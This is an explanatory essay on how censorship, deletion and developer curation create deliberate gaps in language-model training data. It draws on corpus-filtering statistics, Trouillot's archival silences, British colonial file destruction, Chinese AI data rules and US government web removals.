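# Deliberate and systematic gaps in AI training data: how they arise, how to detect them and how to correct them

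## What a deliberate gap in training data is

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting, piece by piece, the text in a very large collection of existing writing, called its training corpus. No corpus holds everything people have written. Pages disappear, scans fail, and developers filter out much of what remains. A deliberate gap is material missing from a corpus because someone acted to exclude it based on its content. That person may be a state censor, an official who deletes a record, or the model's developer.

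A gap in training data can produce errors like one model's answer about Liu Xiaobo, although that answer alone does not prove there was a gap. Liu was a Chinese writer and human rights defender who received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017, according to Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put political questions to models from inside and outside China. One Chinese-developed model replied that Liu was "a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology". According to the study's published list of prompts, the question asked about "the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo", which left little room for confusion about who was meant.

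Why the model gave this answer is unclear. Pan and Xu point out that a wholly inaccurate reply can come from content filtering and blocking, or from a model with little training data on a subject making something up. The three Chinese chatbots that Reporters Without Borders tested gave no information about Liu. Such a refusal at least alerts the user that there is something to look up elsewhere, unlike an answer that invents a Japanese scientist.

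### How a corpus is built

Building a corpus usually starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Many developers get their copies from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 and that has collected web pages since 2008 and provides them for free. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study that found at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, and about a third of the pages were at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

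The archive is large, but it is a non-random sample of the web. The crawler prioritizes addresses near the core of the web's network of links, so it is less likely to visit a page that few others link to. It also follows robots.txt, a file where a site's owner lists the pages crawlers should not visit.

Extraction software removes the code, menus and advertisements that surround the writing on a saved web page. Filtering then removes most of the remaining material. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its training data along with its models. The number of web pages fell as follows.

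| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw pages from Common Crawl, mid-2013 to late 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.7 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of passages repeated across documents | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

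So about one raw page in eighty contributed anything to the training. A low survival rate is not by itself evidence of a gap, because rules on length alone removed 103.4 billion documents, and two-thirds of the pages that passed the filters were exact copies of others.

The last drop in the table comes from mixing, in which developers decide how much of each sort of text the model will see. Ettinger and colleagues divided their pages into 24 topics, scored each page for quality, discarded the lowest-scoring 40% within every topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. They also raised science, mathematics and software far above their natural share of the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes all data selection with one formula, which assigns each document a whole number: 0 removes the document, 1 keeps it and anything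 higher repeats it. Filtering allows only 0 and 1, while mixing also allows larger numbers. The model learns nothing from a document assigned a 0, whether the 0 came from a spam rule or a political instruction.

Developers use the finished mix for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of one. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two much shorter stages on more carefully chosen text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers show the model examples of good replies, train it on pairs of better and worse ones, and reward it for answers that meet some test. They can also train it to decline to discuss certain subjects.

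This distinction matters for explaining the Liu Xiaobo answer. If his name hardly occurs in the pretraining text, the model may have learned nothing about him. But if the text was there and post-training taught the model to avoid the subject, the model is leaving out information it learned, and a search of the corpus would find no gap.

### Missing from what?

A gap in training data exists only in comparison with a target record, the body of text that a developer would want the corpus to represent. For example, a lack of recipes is not a gap in a corpus for a legal research tool. The target record includes text that someone removed or that was never published.

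Albalak and colleagues start from the view that the best dataset is the one that most closely matches the material on which people will evaluate the model. This rule is workable for a model with a single task, but they concede that the target is much less defined for general-purpose pretraining, since users may ask about anything. The current web cannot serve as the target record, because censors and site owners have already shaped what it contains. A set of test questions cannot serve either, because it covers only the subjects its writers thought of. The developer therefore has to choose a target record, and that choice determines what counts as a gap.

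Whether a filter creates a gap depends on what the developer wants the corpus to represent. Olmo 3's language filter removed 6.2 billion documents. This leaves no gap if the developer wants writing in English, but it does if the corpus is meant to represent what people have written about modern Chinese history, because the filter removed most of what participants in that history wrote in their own language.

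The choice matters within a single language as well. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, started from 39.1 billion English pages and kept 87.3% of them with their own looser filtering rules. They calculated that the usual rules would have kept 32.6%. One of the usual rules drops any page on which fewer than 80% of the characters are letters. It is meant to remove garbled text, but it also removes pages full of mathematical formulas. The difference in retention doesn't show that the usual rules discard too much, though Li and colleagues take it as clear proof, since a rule that kept every page would do even better on that measure. Stronger evidence comes from their check on sampled pages, in which between 90 and 95% of the high-quality documents passed the looser rules. But "high-quality" is a judgement about what belongs in the target record, and a developer with another target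 could reasonably judge quality differently. Li and colleagues later removed a further 11 billion pages that scored poorly on writing, coherence, completeness or safety.

### Chance loss and deliberate loss

Once the developer has fixed a target record, every kind of document in it has a survival probability, the chance that a document of that kind reaches the training corpus. Many things lower that chance without anyone intending it. For example, the owner of a small site may stop paying for the server, and the site goes offline before a crawler reaches it. Software can also fail to read a scanned document. Ettinger and colleagues gathered 238 million PDF files, mostly from academic sites, and ran them through software that reads text from page images. They dropped any document in which the software failed on more than one page in 250, regardless of its content.

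Chance loss in this sense can still be uneven. The software presumably fails more often on faint typescript than on clean print, and a crawler is more likely to miss a page with few links pointing to it. Deliberate loss differs because text is missing on account of its content, so the surviving text is a poor guide to the missing text. Statisticians call such data missing not at random.

Deliberate loss has three sources: censorship, deletion and curation. Censorship is carried out by a state or by companies acting under its orders. Pan and Xu observe that after decades of digital censorship, material on protests and other collective action is largely absent from the Chinese text available for training. Deletion is the removal of records by an institution that once held or published them. The End of Term Web Archive, which Common Crawl joined in 2024, copies US federal government websites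 during presidential transitions in case pages are later removed. Curation is the developer's own selection, and its effects can carry over into later datasets. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose developers set out to make every step of training open to audit. They assembled about 450 billion tokens from four public sources and relied on the quality filters that the makers of those sources had already applied. Anything those filters had excluded was therefore also absent from the new corpus, although its developers had made no decision about it.

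These sources can overlap. Pan and Xu quote China's internet regulator as reporting that, during a campaign in 2025, the company BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and drew up strict standards for crawling. BaiChuan, the developer, selected the data, but at the prompting of a state that requires companies to restrict political content.

Requests from publishers are even harder to classify. In September 2025 Common Crawl (2025) released a list of every legal request it had received to leave a site out. Press Gazette found the BBC, *The Guardian* and Reuters on it, along with a single entry from a trade association that covers more than 900 news websites. These publishers act on purpose, but they object to the copying rather than to anything in particular that the articles say, so their absence does not quite fit the definition of a deliberate gap. The loss is still uneven, because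 professional journalism leaves the corpus while much else stays. Common Crawl cites a 2025 paper which found that respecting such opt-outs has almost no effect on models' general knowledge. That finding is less reassuring about a local corruption trial that only one newspaper covered, since a test of general knowledge is unlikely to include a question about it.

### Missing documents and missing details

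The gaps described so far involve the loss of whole documents, but a document can also lose only part of its text. Albalak and colleagues distinguish methods that alter the dataset, by changing how often a document appears, from methods that alter the data point, by changing the text inside it. Ordinary cleaning does both. Ettinger and colleagues cut lines such as "items in cart" from pages they otherwise kept. The pipeline in *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a language model for Turkish, masks personal data, so an article can stay in the corpus without its telephone number.

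A censor can do the same to a news story by keeping the report of an accident but removing the number of dead. This kind of loss is harder to detect, because a count of documents on the accident looks normal and a model trained on them will answer questions about it fluently, giving the official version of events.

Routine deduplication can make gaps worse by removing details that the crawler once saved. When Ettinger and colleagues found a group of near-identical pages, they kept the one with the latest crawl date and deleted the others. Suppose an editor, under pressure, removes one paragraph from a long article, and the crawler has saved the article both before and after. The two versions overlap almost entirely, so the rule would tend to discard the older, fuller one. Ettinger and colleagues had sound reasons for preferring recent pages, and they do not report a case like this.

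### Gaps that developers want

A deliberate gap is not necessarily wrong. After removing duplicates from their PDF collection, Ettinger and colleagues took out a further 4.9% of the documents because they contained sensitive personal information. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, so instead of just searching for names, they checked whether each document was of a type meant for the public. This test keeps the conference paper and removes the bank statement, which few people would want back in the data.

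*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that covers the standard training pipeline, includes safety and ethical constraints among the criteria for data selection. A developer who leaves out working instructions for a nerve agent does so because of what the text says, just as a censor does when removing an essay by Liu Xiaobo. The definition of a deliberate gap must cover both because we can't learn from a method that detects missing text whether the reason for removing it was good. People have to judge the reason separately, and they can do so only if someone has disclosed it. Censors seldom disclose their rules, but Ettinger and colleagues published theirs, along with the share of documents it removed, so anyone who thinks the rule is too broad can argue with it.

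Anyone who suspects a gap in a corpus therefore needs to find out whether it is missing anything that belongs to the target record, how much is missing, and whether the missing material can be restored. If a developer's own filters removed the pages, the first two answers may be in the developer's logs, and the pages may still be in the raw crawl. If a censor took a page down before any crawler reached it, there is no log, so evidence that the page existed has to come from outside the corpus, and there may be no copy to restore.

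## How silences enter archives

Historians use the term archival silence for an absence in the historical record that results from how people made, kept, catalogued or used the records. Much of the thinking behind the term comes from the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), he set out to explain why historians outside Haiti had written so little about the Haitian Revolution. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose against the planters in 1791, and by 1804 they had beaten an army sent by Napoleon and founded Haiti as an independent state.

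In Michel-Rolph Trouillot's account, silence enters history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to build a narrative, and when they decide afterwards which events were significant.

### The four moments in Haiti

People who make a record always leave something out. Caribbean planters, for example, under-reported births among the people they enslaved. They often did not register a baby who seemed unlikely to live, since they could add the child later. In the chapter *The Three Faces of Sans Souci*, Trouillot argues that they did this to make bookkeeping easier, not to hide the births, which mattered a great deal to their supply of labour. Because the missing babies are mostly those who died, a historian who calculated infant mortality from the ledgers would get too low a figure.

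The same chapter follows Colonel Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born former slave who commanded a rebel camp by October 1791. He broke with the French in July 1802, when Henry Christophe and other senior black officers were serving them. The French lost 400 men on one day of their campaign against Sans Souci. Christophe later rejoined the revolution and called Sans Souci to a meeting, where Christophe's soldiers killed him. The papers that the French commander Rochambeau preserved hold more than fifty entries about a minor French general named Fressinet, eleven about Christophe and one about Sans Souci.

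Even so, Trouillot was able to tell the colonel's story entirely from sources that exist in multiple copies. The colonel's rank and his part in the uprising had been in print since the late eighteenth century. Historians had these facts but seldom used them, and usually mentioned him without his rank, origins or even first name. Christophe, who became king, built a palace called Sans Souci, and most people who use the name today mean the palace.

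In another chapter of the book, *An Unthinkable History*, Trouillot discusses significance. In 1790 a colonist named La Barre assured his wife that a slave revolt was impossible. When news of the revolt reached Paris, Jean-Pierre Brissot, who had helped found an anti-slavery society, told the French Assembly that it had to be false, because fifty thousand slaves could not have gathered so fast and acted together. Trouillot argues that Europeans lacked the concepts to understand a revolution by slaves, and that later historians repeated their evasions. Some writers left the revolution out. *The Penguin Dictionary of Modern History*, which covers 1789 to 1945, has no entry for Haiti or Saint-Domingue. Specialists could not ignore the revolution, but many credited it to outside agitators and passed over the rebels' early demands, which included three days a week to work their gardens and an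 end to the whip.

The claim that no European could have conceived of the Haitian Revolution is probably too strong. Trouillot quotes a warning of a "new Spartacus" in the colonies from a French history written before the revolt, though he reads it as rhetoric. His narrower point doesn't depend on that claim. France left plenty of records about the colony, so a shortage of sources cannot explain why French historians neglected the revolution.

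### From the archive to the corpus

Each of Trouillot's moments has a rough counterpart in the making of a training corpus.

| Moment | In the history of Haiti | In a training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Making sources | Planters leave newborn babies out of their ledgers | What people write down |
| Assembling archives | Rochambeau's papers hold one entry on Sans Souci | What crawlers save and developers' filters keep |
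| Retrieving facts | Historians mention the colonel without his rank | Which documents developers sample often |
| Giving significance | A reference work omits the revolution | What evaluations ask about |

The comparison is useful because the remedy depends on where the loss occurred. A developer can repeat good histories of Haiti more often in the training mix, but only if the crawler saved them, and repetition cannot recover a birth that nobody recorded. Evaluations can also affect the earlier steps. If developers choose their filters by how well the resulting model does on a set of questions, they have little reason to keep material on subjects the questions leave out. Trouillot allowed for such overlap, and warned that his four moments were tools for analysis rather than a realistic description of how anyone writes history.

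An archive keeps papers that nobody reads, so a historian can return to them two centuries later with a new question. The analogy with training data fails here, because a person using a language model cannot go back to a document that the developer left out of training, although the developer can if the raw crawl still exists.

A web corpus also differs from an archive in when its text was written. Rochambeau's papers date from the war, but most text in the corpus was written long after historians had decided what mattered. For Trouillot, a textbook that calls the Haitian Revolution a "revolt" is the end product of making history, but a model trains on it as source material. The corpus therefore contains silences from all four of Trouillot's moments before any crawler or filter adds new ones.

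Trouillot's idea of silence also covers much more than deliberate gaps, since some silence is unavoidable. He compares a chronicler to a sports commentator, who would be incomprehensible if he described everything that happened on the field.

### Britain's colonial files

Most of the silences Trouillot describes come from habit and convention, but British officials leaving the colonies followed written instructions. In a telegram of 3 May 1961, the Colonial Office told them which papers to withhold from the incoming governments. According to The National Archives' *Foreign and Commonwealth Office and predecessors*, a catalogue entry for the surviving files, these papers might embarrass the British or other governments; embarrass police, soldiers, public servants or informers; compromise intelligence sources; or be used "unethically" by new ministers. All four criteria concern a paper's content,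 so the resulting losses are deliberate gaps in the strict sense.

Officials were destroying papers before the telegram was sent. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes an official's report that in 1957 "five lorry loads of papers" from Malaya went to the naval base at Singapore for destruction. *Destroying and Doctoring the Empire's Past* (Hurst, 2025) describes officials burning files in India, throwing Ugandan records into Lake Victoria and dumping papers from Sarawak in the South China Sea. The Colonial Office also tacitly encouraged officials in Guiana and Malta to remove particular papers from folders before handing the folders over, so the new government might receive a file that looked complete. Many administrations allowed only white officials to sort the sensitive papers, which kept local staff from learning what was missing. Historians now call this effort Operation Legacy.

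Officials shipped some of the files to Britain, where the Foreign Office stored them. From 1994 it kept them at Hanslope Park, near Milton Keynes. The government repeatedly denied having them. The public learned of the files because veterans of Mau Mau, an armed movement against British rule in Kenya in the 1950s, sued the government over the abuse they had suffered. According to Plaut's *Britain's Secret Colonial Files* (2011), freedom of information requests from the veterans' lawyers finally forced the Foreign Office to act. In May 2011 the foreign secretary, William Hague, promised to release the papers. An internal review put the collection at 8,800 files, but the National Archives now lists 19,957 files and volumes in the series, FCO 141.

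The historian Joel Hebert writes that officials shipped some 25,000 files and burned or sank millions more, but Audra Diptée, a historian at Carleton University, says there is no way to know how many they destroyed. Hebert's estimate of millions is best taken as an order of magnitude.

The release was also less complete than it appeared. About 88,000 files from Hong Kong remain closed, and History Workshop's *Memory Exiled* calculates that FCO 141 makes up only about 18% of the Foreign Office's colonial records. Hurst found no sign that files were destroyed en masse in Hong Kong, and most of the closed files are copies of originals that Britain left behind. Closed files are missing from training corpora just as destroyed files are, but the government could still open them.

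### How historians detect an absence

The simplest evidence of a missing file is a mention of it in another document. FCO 141 includes some destruction records, which show that officials disposed of papers. These records are incomplete, since officials in Kenya had orders to leave no trace of the documents or of their burning. An index can also provide this evidence. Hurst used a freedom of information request to obtain the indexes to the microfilmed Hong Kong files, which show that the files exist although nobody outside the government can read them.

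Numbering can also reveal a loss. If a registry numbered its files in order and files 14 and 16 survive, there was probably a file 15, although a clerk may have skipped the number. Later cataloguing can hide such gaps. The National Archives numbered the colonial files in the order they were stored when they arrived, so the new numbers do not always follow the old sequences. A historian looking for gaps has to use the former references.

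Sometimes the only evidence of a gap is that a certain kind of record ought to exist. The Foreign Office at first said its store held no sensitive files from British Guiana. Richard Drayton, writing for History Workshop, argued that this was hard to believe, because British troops had overthrown an elected government there in 1953 and Britain and the United States had run a covert operation there in the early 1960s. The catalogue of FCO 141 now includes British Guiana, which supports his suspicion. However, this method works only if the historian already knows that something important happened, so it can't reveal an event that left no other trace.

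Rival archives can supply that outside knowledge. In 1972 archivists in Papua New Guinea fiercely opposed an attempt by the territory's Australian rulers to weed out "sensitive" files, according to History Workshop. The same page describes Rose Miyonga's research on the memories and objects that Mau Mau survivors kept for themselves, which she calls "tin trunk archives".

Oral testimony can also contradict an official account or add what it left out. Japanese Americans whom the United States had incarcerated in camps during the Second World War later testified before a government commission, and *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding* (Cherukuri, Moses et al., 2025) credits their testimony with helping to bring about the Civil Liberties Act of 1988. The study also used language models to label 92,191 sentences from 1,002 interviews by theme and sentiment, which makes the collection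 easier to study. Memories change over decades, but survivors and officials seldom have the same reason to leave something out, so agreement between them is good evidence of what happened.

None of these methods can show that an archive is complete. In a report on a discussion of the colonial files, Moffat cites the researcher Mandy Banton's warning that scholars can hardly rule out hidden files, files that officials destroyed, or file names from archivists that obscure the contents.

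### People the index left out

Sometimes the documents survive but the catalogue leaves people out. The Dutch National Archives hold about 10,000 wills, mostly from the eighteenth century, made by people who went to Asia for the Dutch East India Company. In the nineteenth century, Dutch archivists compiled an index that lists only the European men who made wills. It omits their wives, even where a couple made a will together, and everyone else the wills mention.

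An index of testators can lead a reader to Thiberius Domingo, a bookkeeper for the company, but not to the other people mentioned in his will. Domingo freed two enslaved people, Poedak and Bermoela, on condition that they become Christians. He left his estate to an eleven-month-old adopted child. If the child died young, part of the estate would go to Agar Jacobs, a free Christian widow.

Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022) tried to find such people automatically. Handwriting-recognition software had already turned the pages into text, with errors in roughly 5 to 7% of characters. The usual next step is named entity recognition, in which a program marks the names of people, places and organisations. But the wills often refer to enslaved people only by words such as *slaaf* (slave), so the researchers extended the task to people mentioned without a name and added labels for gender, legal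 status and role in the will. Annotators marked up 2,193 pages, about 4% of the collection, with 68,429 annotations. The researchers trained three models on 70% of these, used 10% to adjust the models and tested them on the rest.

When any overlap with the correct passage counted as a success, the models found between 56 and 59% of the people, places and organisations, and between 69 and 73% of the passages they marked were right. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.63 for all three models, but fell to about 0.46 when the researchers required the exact passage. Human annotators also disagreed about where a passage began and ended, so the lower score partly reflects a difficult task.

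For this purpose, misses matter more than false alarms, because a reader can check a wrong entry against the page, but a person the program misses stays hidden while the index seems to include everyone. Luthra and colleagues also give only one overall score for legal status, so it is unclear whether their models find enslaved people as reliably as free ones. They present the results as a baseline to improve on before any archive uses the method, and newer models would probably do better.

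Better recognition would still recover only what the notaries wrote. The wills list many people as property but do not record what those people would have said about themselves. Some writers have filled such gaps with openly invented narratives, which may help readers imagine a life but are not evidence about it.

### Silences that communities choose

Some people missing from the records do not want to be found. A community may keep a ceremony, a burial place or an account of sexual violence to itself, and people who live under a hostile government may have good reason to write nothing down. Treating all of these absences as damage to repair overrides a decision that belonged to the people concerned. Luthra and colleagues accept part of this objection, conceding that "unsilencing" an archive can be a form of disclosure that puts people into new and doubtful categories. They therefore labelled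 gender and legal status only where the wills stated them, and did not try to identify anyone's origin.

One reply is that communities did not choose many of these silences. The enslaved people in the Dutch wills had no say in the index that archivists compiled in the nineteenth century. This is convincing for the index, but their descendants might still object to a public database that lists an ancestor as property. Luthra and colleagues call for constant dialogue among archivists, scholars, governments and the public, but do not say how much weight descendants' wishes should have.

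Deciding who speaks for a community is harder. Trouillot found that local guides at the ruined palace of Sans Souci gladly described the king's feasts and fountains, but few volunteered that Sans Souci was also the name of a colonel whom the king had killed. He argued that Haitian elites used a heroic version of the revolution to support their own claims to power. The colonel's troops were mostly African-born former slaves, and they lost to the officers whom that version celebrates. A silence kept inside a community can therefore protect its powerful members at the expense of others, and anyone who respects such a silence is siding with the powerful.

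A catalogue can sometimes disclose that material exists without disclosing what it says, for example by noting that a community holds testimony on a subject and explaining whom to ask. A developer can likewise leave such material out of the target record, in which case its absence from the corpus is not a gap. But this leaves the final decision to the developer. Although an archive can close a file it opened in error, a developer cannot easily remove a text from a model already trained on it. The community would therefore need to be able to refuse before a crawler collects its material.

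## Censorship and deletion before the data are collected

A crawler can save only what it finds online when it visits, so governments and publishers can change what ends up in a corpus without touching the corpus. An earlier crawl may hold a copy of a page that someone deleted after publication, but crawlers can't collect text that was blocked before it was published.

### How state control changes the text online

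In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) list several ways governments alter large bodies of text: blocking websites, deleting individual messages, adding propaganda and frightening people into censoring themselves. The Chinese government delegates much of this work to technology companies. Pan and Xu explain that these companies must monitor their platforms and remove forbidden content, and that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can fine them or shut them down if they fail.

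A deleted post survives only if a crawler saved it before the censor removed it. Suppose a crawler visits every page of a site once every 30 days, and a censor removes a post one day after it appears. The crawler has about a one in 30 chance of saving that post, but it will certainly save one that stays up for a year. Real crawlers visit most pages less regularly, and they usually cannot see posts behind a login, so the true chance is probably lower.

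Self-censorship leaves even less evidence, because nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write. A company that risks a fine for what its users write has reason to remove more than the rules require, and a user whose posts keep disappearing may stop writing about the subject. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, therefore include self-censorship in their definition of sanitised text, the text that remains after state censorship.

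Approved text stays online when other text is censored, so its share of what remains rises. Of 100 articles about a protest, half might be official. If an official article has a 90% chance of reaching the corpus and an independent one has a 10% chance, about 45 official articles and five independent ones will get through. The official share rises from 50% to 90%, although the government has not published anything extra.

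Official Chinese text reaches the collections that developers use. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl for 326 domains belonging to the Chinese government and state media, and found content from 325 of them. They tested only whether each site was present, so we can't infer from the result how much of the Chinese text in the crawl is official.

Blocking a foreign website affects training data less directly, because crawlers outside the country can still read the site. China has blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia on and off for most of its existence, and completely since May 2015. Yang and Roberts cite an estimate that the 2015 block reduced the site's traffic by about 3 million page views a day. They also cite a study of a 2005 block, which found that even people outside mainland China, who could still edit, contributed less. With fewer readers, they had less reason to write. The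 block therefore reduced the amount of uncensored Chinese text available to all crawlers, including those outside China.

Other governments have also blocked Wikipedia. *Collective Memory in the Digital Age* (2022) cites Turkey and Myanmar, where a ban on every language edition followed a military coup. These bans may harm the local edition more than China's did. The Chinese Wikipedia could still draw on writers in Taiwan and Hong Kong, but most Turkish speakers live in Turkey and most Burmese speakers live in Myanmar, so a national block cuts those editions off from most of their potential writers. However, Turkey lifted its ban in 2020, after less than three years, and a short ban gives a rival site less time to take over.

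### Baidu Baike

In China, the search company Baidu's online encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, took over from Wikipedia. By 2019 it had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as the Chinese Wikipedia, and Yang and Roberts point to researchers who had begun training Chinese language models on it.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia anonymously, and the edit appears immediately. Baidu Baike's editors must register under their real names, and company-appointed administrators review every edit before it appears. The rules are stricter for pages about national leaders, other political figures, political information and the military. According to Yang and Roberts, editors of those pages could cite only government outlets such as Xinhua, the state news agency, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

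Real-name registration discourages people from writing, and review stops some of what they do write. The effect of the rule on sources is harder to notice from outside, because it affects articles that Baidu accepts. An entry on a general can be long and full of references but contain only what state media have reported, so counting entries would not reveal the gap.

Some entries are missing. Yang and Roberts give the examples of the "June 4th Incident", the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, and "Democracy Wall", where people in Beijing put up political posters in the late 1970s. The activists Chen Guangcheng and Wu'erkaixi also had no entries. The Chinese Wikipedia covered all four subjects.

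A missing entry does not prove censorship. Yang and Roberts concede that without an internal list, nobody can know how many absences the government caused. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, similarly cautions that differences between the encyclopedias' articles on the artist Ai Weiwei might reflect greater interest in him outside mainland China. Yang and Roberts therefore tried to create entries themselves, and the site automatically returned an error for titles such as "June Fourth Movement" and "Wu'erkaixi". Lack of interest can't explain the error, since somebody was trying to write the article. But the test works only for titles a researcher thinks to try.

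Citizen Lab also found that only users with special privileges could edit some of Baidu Baike's most sensitive entries. Wikipedia locks pages too, usually to stop vandalism, but it publishes a list of locked pages. Citizen Lab couldn't find one for Baidu Baike. Wikipedia also keeps old versions of its articles, so readers can usually recover a deleted paragraph. If a Baidu administrator rejects a paragraph, the public never sees it, and a crawler can't reach any copy that Baidu may keep on its own servers.

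These rules now affect text in other languages. In January 2026 Baidu launched an international edition in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Japanese, using AI tools to help translate articles from the Chinese site. A translation will presumably leave out what the original left out. A developer collecting Spanish text might save these pages without suspecting that a Chinese company reviewed them before publication.

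### China's rules on training data

Until 2023, Chinese censorship affected training data mainly by changing what was online. The government then began to regulate how developers choose their data. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public.

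Four articles matter most for training data, in the translation published as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023):

- Article 4 tells providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.
- Article 7 requires providers to train on data from lawful sources and to improve the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity".
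- Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities.
- Article 19 requires providers to explain the sources of their training data to inspectors who ask.

An earlier draft looked stricter because it held providers responsible for the legitimacy of their pretraining data sources. The final version dropped this language (Library of Congress, 2023), though the change may be smaller than it seems, since Article 7 still requires lawful sources. None of these articles specifies how a developer should decide whether a particular website is acceptable.

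A Chinese national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 sets detailed rules for excluding content from training data. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Before collecting from a source, which can be a website, a data supplier or an entire open dataset, a developer must check a random sample of its content. If more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer must check again under the same limit and then filter everything that remains.

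The 5% rule can remove far more than the forbidden text. Suppose a news site has 1,000 articles, of which 60 contain something on the forbidden list. That is 6%, so the developer loses all 1,000, including articles on unrelated subjects. If the site had only 40 such articles, the developer could collect from it and keep the other 960. Whether an article is kept therefore depends partly on what else its publisher prints. A newspaper that regularly covers protests may be excluded entirely, including its reporting on other subjects.

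The forbidden list has 29 categories. Many, such as pornography, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or copyright, would be familiar to developers anywhere. Others are political, including harm to the "national image" and to "social stability". According to the commentary in *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, CSET's translation of a draft companion standard, "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The government finalised the standard in April 2025, but CSET had not seen a public copy of the full text.

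To assess compliance with the main standard, reviewers manually check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also run keyword searches or classifiers over at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. The keyword list must contain at least 10,000 terms, and developers should update it every week. So a phrase can become forbidden months after somebody wrote it, and developers may then remove pages that passed the previous check.

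Developers may use foreign data but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, and the standard sets no ratio. CSET's translator notes that "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Much of the Chinese text written outside mainland censorship comes from these places, so a cautious developer might use less of it.

It is unclear how closely companies follow the standard. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter provisions when Chinese companies are competing hard and releasing new models quickly. But Baidu, Alibaba's cloud division and DeepSeek all helped to draft the standard, so they at least know its requirements.

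The government's internet regulator also began a three-month enforcement campaign against the abuse of AI in spring 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2025) that the campaign's initial targets included the use of "illegal, unauthorized or untrue" training data. *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025) reports that by 20 June officials had dealt with more than 3,500 violations involving AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and acted against more than 3,700 accounts. These totals are a poor guide to changes in training data, because the campaign dealt mainly with misuse such as deepfakes. The regulator's statement that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable sources is more direct evidence, but it covers only one company and does not name the sources.

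China introduced further rules and checks in 2026. A four-month campaign that began on 30 April covered the security of training datasets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Rules for AI companions, in force since 15 July, require training data to comply with socialist core values and prohibit output that promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that challenge its own. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that these rules exclude services such as work assistants and question answering. However, a company that uses one model for both kinds of service may find it easier to apply the stricter rule to all its data.

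On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft guidance on data for AI and invited public comment. The Xinhua report *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (Gao, 2026) describes twelve measures, including support for paying for data and clearer liability when data are transferred. The draft seems to focus more on creating a market for data than on political content.

### Removals from US government websites

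When a government removes something it has already published, outsiders have a better chance of documenting the loss. In January 2025 US federal agencies began taking down pages and datasets after executive orders from President Donald Trump. Wikipedia's *2025 United States government online resource removals* (2026) gives one count of over 8,000 web pages and about 3,000 datasets removed or modified. Most of the material concerned diversity programmes, gender identity, public health, the environment and social programmes.

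The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Census Bureau account for about three-quarters of those pages. The count includes pages that agencies only edited and some that they later restored, so it doesn't measure permanent loss. An edit may still affect a corpus more than a deletion, because a crawler that returns to the page will save the new wording without registering an error.

Counting datasets is even harder. *Disappearing Data* (2025), by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that more than 2,000 datasets disappeared from data.gov, the government's main catalogue of open data, in the weeks after the inauguration. By September the catalogue had apparently gained over 50,000 datasets. But the National Security Archive (2025) compared screenshots from before and after the inauguration and found that thousands of datasets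 from the Department of the Interior and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had gone, which the total alone would not have shown. Some of the unlisted datasets may remain on other federal websites, so researchers have to look for them one at a time.

The National Climate Assessments, reports that Congress requires every four years, show how a removal can look more complete than it is. On 30 June 2025 the government closed the website that hosted them, which was the obvious place to look, and NASA then withdrew a promise to host them. But in September NOAA's online repository still held every published assessment except the second, and other organisations had copies.

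Agencies can also make a page harder to find without deleting it. In early 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency removed climate change from its homepage and its list of environmental topics, but left its page on the effects of climate change online. Although the page's text did not change, a crawler that prefers pages with many links pointing to them may now be less likely to add it to a corpus.

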